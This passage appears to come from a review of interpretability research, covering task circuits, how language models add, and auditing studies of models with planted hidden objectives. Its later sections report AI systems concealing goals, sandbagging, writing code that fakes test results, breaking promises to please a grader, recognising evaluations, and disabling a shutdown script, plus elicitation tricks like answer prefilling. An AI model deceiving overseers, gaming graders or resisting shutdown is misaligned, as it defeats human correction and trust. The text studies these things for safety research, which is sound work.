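The coarse circuits were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to it. Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons mattered for most examples of a task. Both patterns remained when Li and Subramani set the ablated parts to their average activity instead of zero.

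For five of the six tasks, ablating the task's coarse EAP-IG circuit did clearly more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. A researcher who had studied only one task could have reported a circuit for it on this evidence.

### Tasks, units and methods

The size of the units explains much of the lack of specificity, at least in the Gemma models. Each model has 234 parts, of which 26 are MLP blocks and the rest are attention heads, so the top 10% is about 24 parts. Under EAP-IG, more than 90% of the parts in these models' circuits were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits for addition and for science questions could hardly have differed. The Llama and Qwen circuits had more room for attention heads, but they also overlapped a lot. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks.

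Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may do work that every task depends on, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form. They add that sharing may be good for a model, since a component that works for many tasks might help with new ones. Earlier researchers often treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues reported that 78% of the heads in an indirect-object circuit also belonged to a circuit for naming the colours of objects. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, though, researchers can't tell whether such heads carry out an algorithm common to the two tasks or are needed for every task.

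Circuits made only of MLP neurons have a different drawback, which is that they leave out attention heads. Ablating the neuron circuit for identifying indirect objects did not change the models' accuracy on that task. This is less surprising given that the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the task consists entirely of attention heads.

Low reuse also doesn't prove that a model lacks a common procedure. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on one Gemma model with features from a sparse autoencoder. Ablating the 256 features that most indirect-object sentences shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each sentence made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. The name-selecting features would vary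 under any procedure that handles Mary and Kelly in the same way but represents them with different features. A better test of consistency would check whether the features play the same role in each sentence, even if the features differ.

A more basic worry is that different discovery methods find different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. When EAP-IG and RelP looked for coarse circuits for the same task, the overlap was 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A difference between a published circuit for addition and one for grammar could therefore come from the methods used to find them. Both methods found that coarse circuits are consistent and neuron circuits are specific, so the choice of method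 doesn't explain that result, but it is a good reason to distrust any particular list of parts.

Some task names seem to correspond to something in the models. The only neuron circuits that overlapped much were those for easy and hard science questions, as we would expect for such similar tasks. Among the coarse circuits, addition's had the most task-specific parts. When Li and Subramani ablated only the parts that belonged to addition's circuit and not to another task's, the models lost 95% of their accuracy at addition and 25% on the other tasks.

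The models evaluated between 57% and 88% of true-or-false expressions correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. A model near the bottom of that range may have no consistent way of doing the task, in which case there is no circuit to find. Researchers should check that a model can do the named task before blaming the units or the method for a failure to find a circuit.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

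A task's circuit summarizes many examples, so it can also hide differences between prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object sentence. They took an attention head that attended to a particular token, split the head's input into contributions from earlier components, and removed the most important contributions until the head no longer attended to that token. The contributions they had to remove, which they call signals, became the connections in the circuit.

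In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. For example, the answer is the first name, Justin, in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". It is the second name, Kelly, in a sentence where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives away a basketball. The wording of the rest of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that mostly depended on the wording.

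One of GPT-2's name movers took part in both kinds of circuit but received very different signals. With Jack and Kelly, four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover used that mark to find the answer. Justin comes first, so this mark couldn't identify him, and the circuit relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals got a description that passed a statistical test, so the details may be wrong. But Franco and colleagues formed the two groups by comparing the connections directly, so the grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions.

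They found something similar when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

Whether identifying indirect objects is one task or several therefore depends on whether the researcher counts components or signals. GPT-2 has largely one circuit for it if we count components, but at least two if we count signals. A developer could reasonably use the single name when deciding which heads to ablate, but should treat the two orders separately when predicting which sentences will cause mistakes, even though the grammar alone gives little reason to do so.

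### Language and arithmetic

Broader categories may fit the parts of a language model better. Language and arithmetic largely depend on different areas of the human brain. In 2005, for instance, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do sums with brackets. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) looked for a similar separation in five language models, using ten tasks.

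They used EAP-IG to score the connections between heads and MLP blocks, and for each task they kept the top 2.5%. They then checked whether the circuit for one task could do another. If B is the task that supplied the circuit and A is the task being tested, they ran the model on a prompt for A but replaced the activity on every connection outside B's circuit with activity from an altered prompt:

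faithfulness = (score with B's circuit − score on the altered prompt) ÷ (score on the original prompt − score on the altered prompt)

A value of 1 means B's circuit does task A as well as the whole model, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

The circuits depended more on the ability required than on the words in the prompt. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" involved similar circuits, but writing out "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it involved a different one. Circuits for arithmetic were little help with subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", or completing "roses, and other" with "flower", and vice versa.

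This result is probably compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that coarse circuits for unrelated tasks were nearly interchangeable, despite the apparent contradiction. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but connect them differently, and Kisako and colleagues counted connections. The studies also used different tests. Ablating a circuit removes blocks that every task needs, whereas keeping only one circuit shows what it can do by itself. Addition was also the only task for which Li and Subramani found specific coarse parts. However, Kisako and colleagues used only EAP-IG, so someone should repeat their work with another method.

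One of Kisako and colleagues' arithmetic tasks asked which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in "6 + 2 * 5". The circuit for this task didn't consistently group with arithmetic or with language, and neither it nor the circuit for calculating could fully do the other's task. In arithmetic as schools teach it, choosing the first operation is a necessary step, so the circuit for calculating would be expected to include it. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't calculate step by step as people do, and may work on several terms at once. Alternatively, a model may work out which operation comes first while calculating, but need further components to give this as its answer.

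### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3) answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough for most of the models' performance. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Each rule favours the right answer only slightly, but together they usually give it the highest score.

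Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule, then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the rule should apply, and fell less on other prompts. When a model got a sum wrong, more of the relevant neurons were involved on average than when it got one right, but they promoted the correct number less strongly. A shortage of relevant neurons was therefore not the usual cause of errors.

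On this account, "addition" describes what the model usually outputs, but no single part of the model performs it. The name doesn't pick out a separate set of neurons either, since only about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. Training can encourage this overlap. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model on both addition and subtraction and found that some of its addition circuits also did subtraction.

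Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves by looking for patterns that people would recognise. A neuron that a person would describe with the rule "the first number is even" could be doing something more systematic.

### Addition by trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more systematic account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number a by its position on a straight line and on several circles at once:

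a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, like the clock networks that learn modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circles would give:

| Numbers around the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
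| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The small circles determine the last digit. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, so that circle alone might not distinguish 95 from 94 or 96.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activity for a number with the nearest point on the fitted helix. In the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Copying the original activity in full raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. They also traced the calculation through the model's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. MLP blocks 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

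On this account, the name "addition" does fit the MLP blocks that turn two helices into one. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which these blocks combine the angles. They assume that the blocks use a trigonometric identity, and acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

The two accounts could be reconciled at the missing step. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they partly explain the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading from the smallest circle, and one that responds to a range of answers could be reading from the largest circle or the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers up to 99 and noticed that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, while Nikankin and colleagues included larger numbers. "Addition" may therefore refer to one procedure for small numbers and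 a looser collection of rules for large ones.

### Months, weekdays and the school method

A mechanism for adding can also be broader than the task people have in mind. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that helps with ordinary sums, months and days of the week. When asked for the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It adds using the same circles it uses for other numbers and converts the result to a month afterwards, whereas someone analysing the task would probably have expected a circle of 12 months.

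Goodfire changed the model's answers about months by moving its activity around these circles, but had to make the circles many times stronger than normal, so the evidence is incomplete. If the account is right, a researcher who looked for separate circuits for "addition" and "calendar questions" would find the same neurons for both. Ablating those neurons to stop the model from adding might also stop it from working out dates.

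In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the total was about 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model could get the exact answer without carrying. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, an explanation it had presumably learned from text written by people.

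The two paths fit the trigonometric account fairly well, since a small circle could supply the last digit and a large one could supply the estimate. "Addition" still correctly describes the task, but a researcher who expected the steps people associate with it would have looked for a carry that this model didn't need. The model's own explanation would have encouraged the same mistake.

The model's errors could be more helpful in showing whether it carries or relies on an estimate. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, and a model whose estimate was too low could give the same wrong answer. But forgetting to carry always makes the total too low, and it can only happen in sums that require carrying. A poor estimate could make the answer ten too high or ten too low, even in a sum like 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry.

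## What behavioural and internal methods find in practice

Researchers who disagree about how Llama adds have no known answer to check their explanations against. They can create a case with a known answer by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people, or another model, to find it. They usually plant it by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples), and they call the result a model organism. Several groups have used model organisms to compare behavioural methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with internal methods, which read or change its activations.

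### An auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and not to reveal this objective. Reward models are automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about invented flaws in these graders, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

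Sparse autoencoders contributed to this success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective from active features. But the training data included documents about the graders' flaws, so a team could also make a lot of progress by searching for suspicious texts. Having both the weights and the data clearly helped a lot, but we can't tell from the game how much the internal tools contributed.

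*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another game from 2025, behaviour alone wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Human teams can't replay such games once they know the answer, so later comparisons mostly use language models as auditors.

### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another followed instructions written in Base64, a code that makes text look like random characters. The third gave advice suited to a woman or, in another version, a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, with or without help from one of the methods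 being tested.

On ordinary questions, the auditor could often infer the secret from the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted tokens. Both methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They generally didn't help when applied to the original models, before fine-tuning, so the useful signal came from the planted secret.

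When the researchers demanded the secret outright, the models mostly refused, and behavioural methods worked best. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had the model write the user's next message. These methods revealed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. Internal methods also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret may not be in its activations at all. Someone reading activations therefore still has to consider what the model is doing at that moment and find a prompt that makes it use what it knows.

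Almost every method failed to uncover the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking the model to reveal it in another language helped.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess. The weaker version of this training used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger version also penalised examples of confessing.

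An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all behavioural. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts. The target had to continue a piece of raw text (58.0% success), write the user's messages (53.2%) or complete the start of an answer (51.6%).

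When the agent had to write those prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so much of their advantage came from the second model's help. Internal tools might also improve with more such help, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already spent some effort on filtering the tools' output.

The value of the internal tools depended on how the target was trained:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on success, in percentage points |
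|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

A tool can lower an agent's success rate by distracting it. Steering a model towards honesty, for example, often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with that tool.

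An internal tool can also find the right feature without anyone understanding what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent investigating the model had no hypothesis about the behaviour and asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found a bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the behavioural tools, however, found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

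A later method draws on both approaches. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights that make a model report its own learned behaviours. The auditor needs access to the model's weights but reads ordinary text. The method succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best internal one. Its lead over behavioural methods may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

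How behavioural and internal methods compare also depends on whether the model explains its decisions, and how honestly. *Pando* (2026) tests models that give honest explanations, false explanations or none. When the explanations were honest, prompting matched or beat every internal method. According to the paper, an internal tool may seem to help only because the auditor using it has asked better questions, so it should be compared with an equally thorough behavioural investigation.

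### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic throughout the model's activations. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, for example, internal methods did unrealistically well on the secret-word model. Their advantage shrank after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation during training.

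Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the seven training methods they used so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with several internal tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

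The oracle's success varied greatly between models that behaved almost alike. On average it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating a directly trained model. It also did badly when the researchers worked the quirk into the data from a model's original training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviours arise. Mixing in unrelated text, Cywiński's remedy, sometimes made a quirk harder to find and sometimes easier. The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. But the experiment shows that a tool's score on one model organism is a poor predictor of its score on another with the same behaviour.

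Whether an internal tool helps also depends on the behaviour being looked for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three internal tools helped an auditor find a planted racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the auditor worse at finding an age bias.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for odd behaviour that they had not planted. They then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. One prompt contained a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma 3, a Google model, answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, and in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

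Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They compared its predictions with and without help from sparse autoencoders, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

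This would explain why such tools do better on planted secrets. A word like "gold" stands out if it is active in a conversation unrelated to gold. But the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that they caused the error.

The result isn't evidence against internal methods in general. Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictor from using ablation, patching and steering, because these could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also kept only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt could explain, which favours behavioural methods.

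Developers most want internal tools for cases where no such edit exists. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used these tools while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. A developer would want to know this, but the researchers had no planted answer to check it against.

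### Pleasing the grader or the user

A behavioural experiment can sometimes reveal hidden aims of this kind. Suppose one model tries to do what its users and developers want, and another tries to do what its grader rewards. Both get the same scores as long as the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these aims by changing what models believed about their graders.

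The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences, because a capable model might recognise a description in the prompt as a test. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers lists built with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer a longer loop. The other version reverses these preferences. The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

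The two preferences have to conflict. In early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. A model that switched to comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. With two opposed versions, the measure is

gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where the rate is how often the model writes comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues first converted each rate r to log-odds, ln[r ÷ (1 − r)], because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is a bigger change (0.70) than going from 50% to 60% (0.41).

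Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party for all three. The check was less successful on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible because the original version already favoured the grader.

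They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The most worrying result concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

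| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The mirror neuron research lacked an experiment like this one, in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. The result is good evidence for the functional claim that, on these tasks, the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The evidence comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the model in other ways, but these side effects could explain the difference only if they were much larger in the late version.

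The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. The model might have one representation of the grader that it uses in every decision, or it might have many separate habits triggered by signs of grading. Some of the late model's written reasoning discusses what the grader would accept, which fits the first possibility, but Højmark and colleagues chose those examples by hand and warn that such reasoning often doesn't match the final action. A developer who wanted to remove the tendency by altering activations would need to know which possibility is right. The experiment also can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, which is a further question about function.

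Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found distinct representations in another model, Claude Fable 5, for training environments that were easier or harder to cheat. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Doing the same in o3, with the two sets of invented documents, would test whether a single representation accounts for the broken promises.

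### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then choosing a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. It advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. Leo Gao opposed this turn to proxy tasks when he defended the pursuit of full understanding.

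In the leading example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers steered it away from this recognition with a direction taken from a single pair of prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more research effort, did no better. The researchers couldn't explain in any detail how the model recognised a test and didn't need to, but they had to check that the steering had suppressed this recognition and hadn't caused the misaligned behaviour itself.

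Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that the team found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than simpler tools at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that natural-language autoencoders, a closely related method, are good even at suggesting unexpected explanations. They examined four published cases in which one had suggested a cause, and found that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour.

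The advice to choose a task before opening up the system resembles Krakauer's, but "task" means something different here. Marr explained what a cash register does by analysing the register's own task, addition. "Stop Sonnet from noticing tests" is a proxy task that the researchers use to measure whether their work is useful, and it needn't describe anything that Sonnet computes. A badly chosen proxy task mainly wastes the researchers' time, whereas a mistaken analysis of the system's own task gives a false account of the system.

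A behavioural study can also be a task analysis in nearly Marr's sense, as when a team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be switched off before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They had worked out which task the model was trying to do without using internal methods.

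### Improving the score without understanding the model

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic review, raises the problem that the harder people optimise a measure, the less it may reflect what they care about (Goodhart's law). *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues further that researchers can't pursue understanding and a score at the same time, because the score will take priority. Its example is the natural-language autoencoder. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had, so a good score wouldn't show that anyone understood the model.

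Google DeepMind accepts that a method can do well on a proxy task without achieving the real goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways in which a proxy differs from the real goal, and to change the proxy when it stops being informative. It also says that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers find a planted objective, as in the game that Marks and colleagues ran, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

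Results on those two tasks support both sides. Internal tools did well at finding planted objectives, partly because fine-tuning had made the objectives conspicuous, so researchers who kept improving their tools on such models could have raised their scores without getting better at explaining ordinary models. But Karvonen and colleagues discovered this problem using the second kind of task. The team's answer therefore works only if researchers keep building new proxies that their favourite tools might fail, and take the failures seriously. It is less helpful for questions such as whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, because researchers may have no independent way to check the answer.
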